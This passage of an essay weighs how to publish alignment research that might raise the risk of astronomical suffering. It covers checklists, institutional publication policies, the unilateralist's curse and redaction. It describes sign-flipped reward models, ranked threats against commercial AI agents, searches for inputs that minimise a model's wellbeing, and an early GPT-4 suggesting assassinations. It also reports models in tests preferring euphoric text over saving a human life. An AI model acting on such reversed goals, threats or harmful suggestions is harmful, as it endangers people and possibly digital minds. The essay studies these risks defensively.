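If such results hold up, one more human-written paper on a well-measured problem will change little. If a laboratory could find an equally good method within a week, t would fall to about 0.02 years. With h at 10%, the paper would then have about a 0.2% chance of mattering, for better or worse.

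But automation could also make published research more influential, because the agents start from it. Chen and colleagues found no improvement when they gave some of the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point. They stress that this doesn't show human ideas are useless, since all the agents had read the same literature. A paper that few people would have noticed could reach every agent that searches for its subject, and an agent could test its method the same day. Obscurity might therefore no longer make a paper with a dangerous method safe.

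Papers that define a problem may have the most influence. The agents improved the behaviours that the benchmarks measured, but none of the ten was a tendency to create or neglect suffering minds. A good test for near misses could direct much automated work towards preventing them. Chen and colleagues found that improving scores on a single benchmark didn't generalise, so researchers would probably need several tests. Such tests would also carry a risk, because a detailed scale of what is worst for minds is the information Yudkowsky wants to keep out of early systems.

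Research on near misses is also poorly suited to automation at present. Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure, partly because an automated researcher's mistakes are more dangerous where only human judgement could catch them. Nobody has a reliable measure of whether an AI's idea of a good life would suit minds that don't yet exist. Until somebody develops one, a careful human argument about what to measure may change what gets built more than another training method would.

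## How to judge a paper before publishing it

An author with a finished draft can't settle how developers will build AGI or how much suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause. But the author can work out which arguments about s-risk apply to the draft, and for many drafts few of them will. Six questions cover the main ones:

1. Does the paper help a system represent what people find worse than death?
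2. Does it make control transferable to whoever holds the system?
3. Does it affect threats or conflict between AIs?
4. Does it bear on creating minds that might suffer?
5. Who would use it, and would they have found it anyway?
6. Is the benefit as specific as the harm?

This checklist combines arguments from the literature. Nobody has tested whether authors who use it make better decisions, or whether two authors would give the same answers about the same paper.

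Questions 1 to 4 come first because they concern the paper's content, which its author knows well. If the answer to all four is clearly no, the main remaining risk is that the paper helps humanity survive into a bad future. Most people would accept that risk, so the author can probably publish. An author who answers yes to any of the four also needs to answer questions 5 and 6, which are harder because they depend on what other people will do.

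### What each answer implies

An author can answer the question about fates worse than death by imagining an engineer who implements the paper exactly as written. If the resulting system could rank terrible outcomes and would use that ranking to choose its actions, the paper could contribute to sign flips, near misses and threats. A method for learning everything people care about provides such a ranking, but a method for predicting which summaries readers like does not. Language models already learn some representation of cruelty from their training text, so a paper that only locates this representation adds less risk than a paper that builds it into a system's goals. The answer is fairly reliable for the paper's own method, but much less so for methods other researchers might develop from it.

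On the question of control, an author can replace the intended goal with its opposite and see whether the method still works. If a technique for making a model honest is just as good at making it deceptive, whoever controls the system can use it for either purpose. Guest and colleagues describe a real case of obedience without restraint. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to be harmless. A tester of the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, and got a reply suggesting the assassination of named leaders of the field. Authors can often try the reversal on existing models, which makes this answer more reliable than most of the others, but they still can't learn from it who will control a far more powerful system.

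Papers on bargaining and commitment clearly affect conflict between AIs, and so do papers on methods that make an AI care strongly about something others could threaten. Authors can ask whether a method makes agreements easier or only makes one side's commitments more believable, and what would happen if only one side adopted it. Even careful answers are unreliable, because they depend on how threateners would react. If a paper does affect conflict between AIs, that is therefore a better reason to show the draft to someone who studies bargaining than to withhold it.

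Nobody can currently tell whether a future system would suffer under a given training method. But authors know whether their method confines or deceives a system, whether it relies on heavy punishment, and whether it makes large numbers of copies cheaper to run. Publishing a method that does any of these things could do harm if the systems can suffer. It might not do harm overall, since a method that prevents an AI takeover might also protect digital minds.

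The question about users is more about the size of a paper's effect than its direction. A method that the leading companies would soon find anyway might still help a weaker competitor or a cruel government, so an author should answer the question separately for each group of likely readers. An author can easily check whether anyone has published something similar and whether companies have a commercial reason to look for it, but it is harder to guess what companies already know in private. Guest and colleagues use similar reasoning to advise funders. They recommend work that reduces risk a great deal relative to how much it increases an AI's usefulness, because developers already have reason to pay for usefulness.

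An author can compare a paper's benefit with its harm by describing each in one sentence, stating who would do what and what would happen next. "A developer runs this test before training and catches a reversed reward" is specific, while "this contributes to safer AI" is too vague. If only one sentence is specific, it should usually count for more, as in Byrnes's firefighter rule. If both are specific, the paper is probably mixed, meaning it does good on some plausible views and harm on others.

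Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a reason not to apply this test too strictly. They argue that accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause, so requiring a direct link between a paper and a failure would exclude work with indirect benefits, such as research that makes safety features cheaper or improves an organisation's attitude to safety. This is a good reason to count indirect benefits, but it is also a reason to count indirect harms. The test's result also depends on how hard the author has tried to imagine harm, so it is more reliable if somebody else writes the sentence about harm.

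Suppose a draft shows how to find a language model's representation of suffering and strengthen the model's concern about it. The method connects the model's knowledge of terrible outcomes to its behaviour. A developer could use it to correct a model that is indifferent to suffering, but a malicious operator could run it in reverse to make a model cruel. The method might also make the model an easier target for threats. Companies have little commercial reason to develop it, so the paper could make it available years early. The author shouldn't publish this draft as it stands. Most of the danger comes from the technique for changing the model's concern, and much less from the one for finding the representation.

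### How published procedures compare

Several organisations have published rules or advice on what to release. *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) explains why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, stopped publishing most of its results. *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out the AI company Conjecture's procedure for handling information hazards, risks of harm from spreading true information. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations for responsible publication. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a 2023 LessWrong post, contains the procedure closest to the s-risk debate. "Prosaic" alignment research tries to align AI systems built with roughly current methods.

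| Procedure | Main question | Who decides | Place of s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* | Would the work advance capabilities more than alignment, raise s-risk or extinction risk if developers used it, or make AI easier to sell? | The author, after consulting others | Part of one of the three tests |
| MIRI | Is there a specific safety benefit to releasing the result? | MIRI, by an explicit decision | Absent from its five summary reasons |
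| Conjecture | Could the information speed up progress towards AGI? | All project members, with approval from trusted outsiders | Outside the policy's scope |
| Partnership on AI | How can researchers share work responsibly when people might misuse it? | No single body, since the advice is for three groups | Not singled out in its stated aims |
| Guest and colleagues | How far would the work reduce accidents and misuse, how far might it increase them, and can anyone mitigate the increase? | Governments, foundations and similar funders, with outside experts | No specific discussion |

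Most of these procedures focus on whether research speeds up AI or helps people misuse it. A paper that doesn't speed up AI could still raise s-risk. For example, Conjecture's policy covers only AGI capabilities, so it would not cover a method that gave an AI a detailed account of human values without making it more capable. The company's examples of information to protect include code that trains networks faster, and even its interest in using a known technique to do so.

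MIRI worried that nobody can predict where a basic insight will lead, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds on a result, so users know how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and an alignment insight like this would be best shared widely. Probability theory alone doesn't let anyone build a program that recognises cats, but it was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. MIRI thought its own work might turn out to be like either one, and that it could take a long time to find out which.

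Effects on s-risk are similarly uncertain, since an abstract paper on what makes preferences coherent might later help someone build a general value learner. But MIRI had other reasons for secrecy. Its researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of every idea before mentioning it.

Conjecture labels each project secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, while a private one is open to particular groups. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the company's information-hazard coordinator has to justify a refusal. Before the company makes private information public, all project members and a strong majority of trusted outside experts must agree.

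It is unclear whether Conjecture still follows this policy, or whether MIRI's research is still closed by default. In the forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee confirmed that the institute had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding progress towards superintelligence, but did not say whether the rule had ended. The employee also described more recent work on technical governance and a book for the public, so the rule probably affects less of MIRI's work than it did in 2018.

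The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* lists malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences among its concerns. These categories are broad enough to include a near miss, but only an author who already knew about near misses would look for one.

Guest and colleagues add a danger that the six questions don't cover, a false sense of security. A test for reversed signs might lead developers to skip other checks, or to trust a system whose idea of happiness is wrong even though its sign is right. A paper that seems harmless could therefore be mixed. Authors can check for this danger by asking what developers might stop doing once they have the new method.

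*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* also includes some arithmetic, adapted from Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback. In Christiano's model, A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. B is how much they speed up capabilities, compared with what they would do if they worked on capabilities directly. C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety by a month. The harm as a fraction of the benefit is then

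A × B × C.

Christiano guesses 1% to 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, which would make the harm 1% to 10% of the benefit.

*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* applies the same letters to a single publication, but A now compares the number of people who would use it for alignment with the number who would use it for capabilities. A small A therefore makes a paper look worse, whereas in Christiano's model it means that there are few safety researchers and that they do little harm. As a result, the two calculations can give very different impressions of the same research. The post says that reliable numbers are almost impossible to find, and suggests not sharing a paper openly if its safety depends on one of these unknown quantities turning out well.

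The arithmetic covers only capabilities and commercial appeal. The post's author recommends finding a common unit for extinction risk and s-risk but doesn't provide one, so even the published test most directly concerned with s-risk still leaves an author with much the same problem. The first four of the six questions at least break that problem into parts, but they don't provide a common unit either.

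### Nanda's objection

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objected in the comments on *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* that people new to the field already worry far too much about the harm their work might do. Many become paralysed, and some give up. Their first projects are very unlikely to have much effect, yet the test requires them to answer questions about distant consequences that Nanda struggles to answer for his own work. Asking for a senior researcher's approval can also discourage publishing, and Nanda said he would publish fewer blog posts if he had to show each one to someone eminent first.

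The post's author replied that a basic assessment should take only a few minutes, and that publishing can have irreversible consequences. Nanda answered that almost every internet comment has irreversible consequences, so what matters is their likely size. Another commenter, who was seriously concerned that alignment research had accelerated AI, agreed with Nanda and worried more about experienced researchers who had made real progress on general problems.

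The author accepted this for capabilities but not for s-risk. An author who thinks a paper is good enough to publish, but safe only because nobody will use it, seems to hold two incompatible beliefs.

They are compatible, because a paper can have a small chance of being useful and still be worth publishing. But a small chance of use doesn't make a harmful paper beneficial. Suppose that a method, if developers adopted it, would prevent 2 units of suffering and cause 5. The expected net harm is 3 units if adoption is certain, and 0.0003 units if the chance of adoption is one in 10,000. The paper is still harmful in expectation, but publishing it is a much smaller mistake, and a beneficial paper by the same author would matter equally little. Nanda's argument supports spending less time on the decision, but it gives newcomers no reason to ignore a specific danger they have already noticed.

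The author later added a note saying that he endorsed the post less strongly and now agreed with Nanda. He wrote that he had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous research might be, and that his determination never to advance capabilities, even indirectly, had slowed his own progress. He still thought the analysis could be useful. The note is evidence, from one person, that this kind of caution can hold researchers back. He explained his change of mind mainly in terms of inexperience and capabilities, and didn't deny that partial alignment can raise s-risk.

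A newcomer could reasonably spend ten minutes on the first four questions and ask for help only if one of the answers is clearly yes. Most first papers would need no further review. The main reason to be more careful than Nanda suggests is that automated researchers can now find and test obscure ideas.

### The unilateralist's curse

A careful author can still be wrong, and the danger grows if several people have the same result. Suppose ten researchers independently discover a harmful method, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. Any of them can publish alone. The probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the probability that at least one publishes is

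1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Because of this problem, called the unilateralist's curse, a group of well-meaning people will probably release the method even if each of them is right nine times out of ten.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, apply the unilateralist's curse (Bostrom et al., 2016) to the groups that use published research. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are very careful, the least careful 10% may be the most likely to build and deploy a dangerous system. An author who judges a paper by how a typical reader would use it may therefore underestimate the risk.

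Deciding as a group can help, but the rule for deciding matters. In the table's example, ten people judge a paper independently, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the paper is harmful or safe.

| Rule | A harmful paper appears | A safe paper doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 65% | Almost never |
| At least six must agree to publish | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Any one person can veto | Almost never | 65% |

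A veto reverses the curse by letting the most pessimistic person decide for everyone. Conjecture's rule has some of this problem, since every project member must agree before private information becomes public. With five members and the same error rate, at least one would wrongly object to a safe paper 41% of the time. A majority vote is the only rule in the table that keeps both kinds of error rare. Few authors can find ten reviewers, but even with three, a majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

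Someone who thinks a harmful paper could do astronomical damage might still prefer a veto. Wasil and colleagues point out that researchers can publish a withheld result later but can't withdraw one that has spread. This favours waiting when the decision is close, but delay can also have irreversible effects. For example, a warning about sign errors is no use once a system with a reversed goal has taken control.

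The benefit of voting depends on reviewers judging independently. If all ten reviewers have never heard of near misses, they may all approve the same dangerous value-learning paper. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate is 10% under every rule in the table, the same as with one reviewer. An author should therefore look for reviewers who think differently, such as one who takes downside-focused views seriously and one who thinks most fears about publication are exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues recommend that laboratories set up review boards with members from both safety and security teams, and use a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publication. Such a board would need someone who knows about s-risk, because a general questionnaire about catastrophe may not cover it.

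Consulting more people also makes a leak more likely. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. At the same rate, the chance for three reviewers would be about 86%. An author with a seriously dangerous result should therefore choose a few reviewers carefully rather than send the draft to everyone whose opinion might help.

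The LessWrong post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a norm that could make such consultation safer. An "exfohazard" is information that endangers other people if it spreads. Under the norm, someone who receives a result in confidence doesn't pass it on if the sharer considers it dangerous, even if the recipient disagrees. People may be more willing to ask for advice if they know the adviser won't publish the idea.

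Authors who can't consult anyone can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. If a result is valuable and fairly easy to find but nobody has published it, other people may have found it and decided to keep it private. The lack of publication is only weak evidence that the result is dangerous, because others may not have thought of it. This evidence should count for more when the author knows that careful researchers have worked on the same problem and published nothing.

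## How to narrow a publication so that its benefit stays and its risk goes

An author whose paper has both benefits and risks can often change the draft instead of publishing all or none of it. In his exchange with St. Jules, Byrnes suggested looking, case by case, for "narrowly-tailored approaches to modifying the publication" that would remove the risk and keep the benefit, but he gave no method for finding them. Researchers in related fields have tried or proposed several such modifications, mostly to prevent misuse, but nobody has tested whether they reduce s-risk.

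An author can start by marking which parts of the draft the benefit depends on and which parts the harm depends on. Suppose a paper presents a detector for signs of distress in AI models, along with the thousand prompts that caused the most distress. Developers need the detector and perhaps twenty prompts to check it, but only someone who wants to cause distress needs the other 980, so the author can delete those with little loss of benefit. If the benefit and the harm depend on the same part, deleting it removes both, and the author has to change something else, such as who reads the paper.

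### Changing what the paper contains

The simplest edit is to publish a finding without the code, data or trained weights behind it. This stops people who could run the code but couldn't write it. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, it also hampers defenders who couldn't write the code themselves, and other researchers often respond to such a paper by building the missing tools. Leaving out the code also makes the result harder to check.

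Withholding code gives less protection when AI agents can write it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five AI models to design and build experiments that would be troubling if the models under study could suffer. One experiment searched for inputs that would minimize a model's apparent wellbeing, and GPT-5.5 wrote scripts for it from a high-level design in the prompts. However, Cassel and colleagues were studying how models treat each other, not how well the scripts worked.

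An author can also restrict a method to a limited task, but this reduces the risk only if the method depends on the task. For example, a technique that learns how people want their calendars arranged can't easily learn what they think of torture if it relies on a day having 24 hours. A general technique could still learn this, even if the author only demonstrated it on calendars. Building the task into the method makes it less general, and generality is often what makes a paper interesting to other researchers.

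If a method has to learn about bad outcomes, the author can follow Yudkowsky in giving death and everything worse than death the same label. The invented scores below show the effect.

| Outcome | Score with a full ranking | Score with a single label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies quickly | −100 | −100 |
| Everyone suffers for a year and then dies | −1,000 | −100 |
| Vast numbers of minds suffer for millennia | −1,000,000,000 | −100 |

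After a sign flip, a system with the full ranking would aim for the third outcome. A system with the single label would score all three at +100, so it would have no reason to choose any but the easiest, probably the first. But the label has to apply to the whole outcome. If the system added −100 for each victim, a sign flip would reward it for every death, and it might create minds to kill them.

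The drawback is that a system working as intended might pick the worst outcome if all its options were terrible. Yudkowsky proposes the label for a limited-task system that avoids all terrible outcomes, and he would have the system tell its operators about less serious harms. The label keeps the distinction between terrible outcomes and the worst ones out of the system's goal, but a language model already knows that distinction from human writing.

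Authors can also leave out detailed descriptions of the worst outcomes. Datasets are a bigger concern than vivid prose. A paragraph about torture adds little to what novels and history books already contain, but a table of ten thousand terrible outcomes with a score for each is almost a ready-made goal for a sign-flipped AI. But leaving out the data makes it harder for readers to check whether a safety test covers the worst cases.

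Shevlane and Dafoe suggest another option, which is to put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those in preference to riskier material. For example, a researcher with a value-learning method could release a test for reversed goals and wait until developers used it before publishing the method. This takes extra work, and people can sometimes use defensive knowledge to improve an attack, such as by studying a published detector to learn how to avoid detection.

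Safeguards in published code are easy to remove. GPT-5.5's scripts wouldn't run unless the user typed an option acknowledging the risk, which anyone could do. Such a safeguard may still prevent a near miss by stopping a careless person, though it won't stop a cruel one.

Authors shouldn't rely on whoever copies an experiment to add protections. When Cassel and colleagues asked AI agents for experiments that set models impossible tasks, 29% of Claude Opus 4.8's experiments gave the models under study a way to leave, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's and 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Across the experiments, the agents added protections more often when the user described the work as AI welfare research than as safety research. An author whose method might cause suffering can build a way to leave into the published code and turn it on by default.

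### Changing who reads the paper, and when

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure. Researchers can publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material only with vetted people, or delay publishing it while disclosing that it exists and explaining why they are withholding it. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. A safety researcher could likewise publish the evidence for a claim without everything needed to build the system.

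OpenAI used both delay and selective sharing for GPT-2. According to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company released the smallest of four versions in February 2019, two larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, four outside organisations studied possible harms, some with early access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. One examined how extremists might use the model, and another studied how easily its writing fooled people.

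Solaiman and colleagues found little evidence of misuse. People on public forums discussed it, but most seemed to lack the skill to do much. This doesn't show that the delay prevented harm, because there might have been little misuse anyway, and OpenAI couldn't observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The delay also didn't stop others from building similar models. Two students at Brown University published one in August, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers.

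GPT-2 came in several sizes, so OpenAI could learn from a weak version before releasing a strong one. An idea for inferring human values has no weaker version to release first, but its author can publish it in stages: first the problem, then a test for failures, and only later the method. This helps only if somebody uses the time between stages to look for dangers or build protections.

Sharing with selected readers first has drawbacks. OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately, and leaks can happen quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, which leaked after 12 days. Early readers may also hold back criticism for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral board, rather than the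 developer, choose these readers. A single author can similarly ask a colleague outside the project to pick the reviewers.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had released. The author contacted the company within a day of their release. The paper gives enough detail to support its findings but leaves out identifying information and any tools, code or exact steps that would make the attack easy to repeat.

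The author judged that publishing added limited risk, because suitable agents were widely available and the attack needed no special skill. But leaving out the steps achieves less when an attack is easier to rediscover. It may still have slowed casual imitators, though readers have to take more of the evidence on trust. It made sense to contact the company first because it maintained the dataset and could change it. If a flaw is in a general method for learning values, there may be no single owner to warn.

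The closest precedent for s-risk comes from research on AI consciousness. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) propose that organisations share information with the public, other researchers and the authorities, but only as far as they can without helping irresponsible people create conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm. A team that believed it had built a conscious system should generally not publish the full technical details, especially if the system's abilities would tempt others to copy it. The team could still show sensitive information to vetted experts and authorities.

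The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would go further and ban such research worldwide for now. Butlin and Lappas disagree, partly because developers might create conscious systems by accident. They cite the AI architecture Perceiver, whose designers unintentionally reproduced parts of what consciousness requires under one theory. Research on the conditions for consciousness could help developers avoid meeting them, and research on the causes of suffering could help them prevent it.

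Under Butlin and Lappas's principle, authors should separate understanding from instructions. This works well for a finished system but less well for a list of conditions for consciousness, because one developer could use the list to avoid building a conscious system and another could use it to build one. The principle also doesn't include a way to recognise an irresponsible person. Butlin and Lappas offer it as a basis for voluntary commitments, so its effect depends on who adopts it.

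### A paper on sign errors

Suppose an author drafts a paper on how reversed signs get into training code. The draft proposes a test for errors like the one at OpenAI in 2019 that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty for unnatural language. A developer first trains a small model on the reward alone and checks that the reward rises, then trains it on the penalty alone and checks that its writing stays close to the original. Testing the two separately catches a double error that might be hard to notice when the model's output still looks fluent.

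The draft can help developers find a reversed goal before they train a powerful system. The main risk of suffering comes from its demonstration. To show how bad a sign error could be, the author reversed a detailed model of human values, and the draft includes the reversed model and a set of its worst outputs. Someone could download the model and use it as a goal. The draft also names two companies whose current code contains errors that ordinary checks miss, which could help a saboteur.

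The author can replace the model of human values with one that rewards any mention of the colour blue. The test works just as well, and a reversed system would only avoid mentioning blue. The author can also tell the two companies about their errors and wait for them to fix the code before publishing. The new demonstration is less alarming, so some readers may not bother to run the test. Waiting also delays the warning for everyone else.

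Some risk remains in the edited version. The test could give developers a false sense of security, so the author should state that it detects only reversed signs. A saboteur could design an error that passes the test, but anyone able to change a company's training code could probably do harm without reading the paper. The author should publish the edited version with the code for the test, because leaving it out would mainly discourage developers from using the test.

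### A paper on inferring complete human preferences

Suppose a team has developed a method for working out a complete account of what people value by having them compare thousands of imagined futures. An AI that used this account would be less likely to cause suffering through ignorance. But if a developer made the account the goal of a powerful system, doing so could lead to sign flips, other near misses and threats.

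The team first deletes all comparisons between outcomes worse than death and gives those outcomes a single label. It then limits the demonstration to a home-care robot that learns how a resident wants things done. These edits don't remove the risk, because the method would still work if a reader replaced the robot's data with comparisons between whole futures, and a language model could write the questions for those comparisons in an afternoon.

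To remove most of the risk, the team has to leave out the general algorithm. It can still publish a finding that helps with limited tasks, such as evidence that people answer more consistently when a question describes a specific situation. It can also publish a version of the algorithm that works only with a fixed list of household tasks.

By publishing only the limited version, the team gives up most of its scientific contribution, and perhaps the credit for it if another group publishes the general method first. Robots that use the limited version will also miss some of what people care about. The published finding could still help somebody else develop the general method, or a team member could leak it. The team could show the full version to a few people who study near misses, who might discover how it fails. If the team can't find a narrow version that is useful by itself, it should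 publish nothing for now.

### A paper on how AI agents respond to threats

In the third draft, a researcher has AI agents bargain over computing time. Some agents threaten to hurt simulated creatures that the others are told to protect. The researcher finds that agents trained to refuse all threats receive fewer of them, provided the threatening agents know about the policy. The draft also ranks the most effective threats against each of five commercial models and includes their exact wording.

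Developers could use the main finding to build agents that nobody gains by threatening, but the ranking could help threateners choose whom to threaten and what to say. They might then make more threats, some of which would fail and be carried out. The experiment itself could also cause harm if the simulated creatures could suffer.

The researcher can rerun the experiment with threats to destroy worthless tokens, and publish the main finding without the ranking or the wording. The five developers need the ranking to fix their models, so the researcher sends it to all of them at the same time. If only one developer learned to make its agents refuse, threateners who didn't know about the change might keep making threats and carrying them out. The researcher can publish the ranking once nobody uses those five models, because it will then be much less dangerous.

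The edited study is less convincing, because agents may not treat a threat to a token like a threat to a mind, and outside researchers can't check the results for each model. The general findings could also help someone who makes threats. Cassel and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more concern for another model when that model expressed more distress. This finding is useful to anyone studying how agents cooperate, but it could also lead a manipulator to try faking distress. The researcher should publish the edited paper if another group's tests also find that the policy of refusing threats works. Otherwise, it's better to share the finding with developers and wait to publish.

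### Missing parts that readers can restore

An edit prevents harm only if dangerous readers can't work out what the author removed. Let H be the harm the removed part would cause, q the chance that such readers restore it, and L the benefit the edit sacrifices. The edit is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × H > L.

Suppose H is 4 units and L is 0.5. If nobody can restore the missing part, the edit prevents 4 units of harm and loses 0.5 units of benefit. If the chance of restoring it is 80%, the edit prevents only 0.8 units of harm, still slightly more than the loss. At 90% it prevents 0.4 units, and the author would do better to leave the part in or withhold the whole paper.

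An author can estimate q by giving the edited draft to a colleague who hasn't seen the original and asking them to work out the missing part within a day. An AI agent could try this too, though using a commercial one sends the draft to the company that runs it. If either succeeds quickly, the edit offers little protection.

Redactions can also attract people who might misuse the work. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention after GPT-2's announcement prompted talk of misusing it. That talk had declined by mid-May and apparently led to little, but a more dangerous result might attract more capable people. An author can reduce this danger by briefly stating what kind of material is missing, such as "prompts" or "training data", without describing how powerful it is. Not mentioning the redaction would attract even less attention, but it would mislead readers who assume they have the whole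 method.

Reviewers can't properly assess evidence they haven't seen. Even without redactions, safety researchers may rarely check each other's claims. In a small pilot study that he coded alone, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent test of its central claim. Routinely withholding material would make such checks even rarer, and it could give researchers an excuse to hide weak results, a danger Navaie calls "selective opacity".

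His remedy is to make the decision to withhold something open to challenge, even if the material stays secret. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would complete a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or restricted access could reduce it
- which level of disclosure the committee has chosen
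- when, or under what condition, it will reconsider

A public log would record the type of material, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the committee members. If someone objected, a second committee would review the decision, and at least half of its members would not have served on the first committee.

This is a lot of work for one author, who could get some of the same protection from a short note on what was left out, a date for reconsidering, and two reviewers who see the complete paper. The form also needs a question for s-risk, because its current question is about who might misuse the material, and in a near miss the danger comes from a developer who uses it as the author intended.

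### When the benefit and the risk depend on the same content

Some papers can't be narrowed because the same method produces both the benefit and the risk. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* described a way to measure "functional wellbeing", the degree to which an AI behaves as though things are good or bad for it. The researchers then searched for "euphorics", text and images that raise a model's wellbeing as much as possible, and presented them as a practical way to make AIs happier. Reversing the search produces "dysphorics", which lower wellbeing as much as possible, so anyone who knows how to make euphorics also knows how to make dysphorics.

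If these models or their successors can suffer, the method could relieve or cause suffering on a large scale. The researchers caution against work on dysphorics without strong support from the research community, but they also published examples, and they say some of the images were useful for checking their measurements. The Center for AI Safety put the paper, with its full experimental details, online in a format designed for AI agents. Euphorics can be risky too, since some models in contrived tests chose the euphoric text over saving a human life.

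When a paper's benefit and risk come from the same content, the best option is often to limit which readers get that content. Users can benefit from the measurements alone, which suggest that models respond well to thanks and creative work and badly to abuse. Only developers need the search method, which they can use to improve their systems. The researchers could have published the measurements and offered the method only to developers and a few outside experts. This would have made the work harder to check, and developers could still have misused the method, but it would have reached far fewer people who might want to reverse it.

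If the benefit depends on the public knowing, as with a warning that many developers need, sharing the paper privately won't work. The author then has to treat the paper as mixed and decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. If the benefit can wait, the author can delay publication until a specific protection is in place, for example until the leading developers routinely test for reversed goals. Without such a condition, a delay may only postpone the harm.

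Sometimes the best choice is not to produce the dangerous material. Butlin and Lappas accept that some research, such as parts of biological weapons research, creates information hazards so great that nobody should do it, though they don't think this is true of AI consciousness research. In s-risk research, a detailed ranking of fates worse than death could be an example. For limited tasks, developers can get much of the protection they need from a single label for all such fates, without compiling a ranking that could leak.
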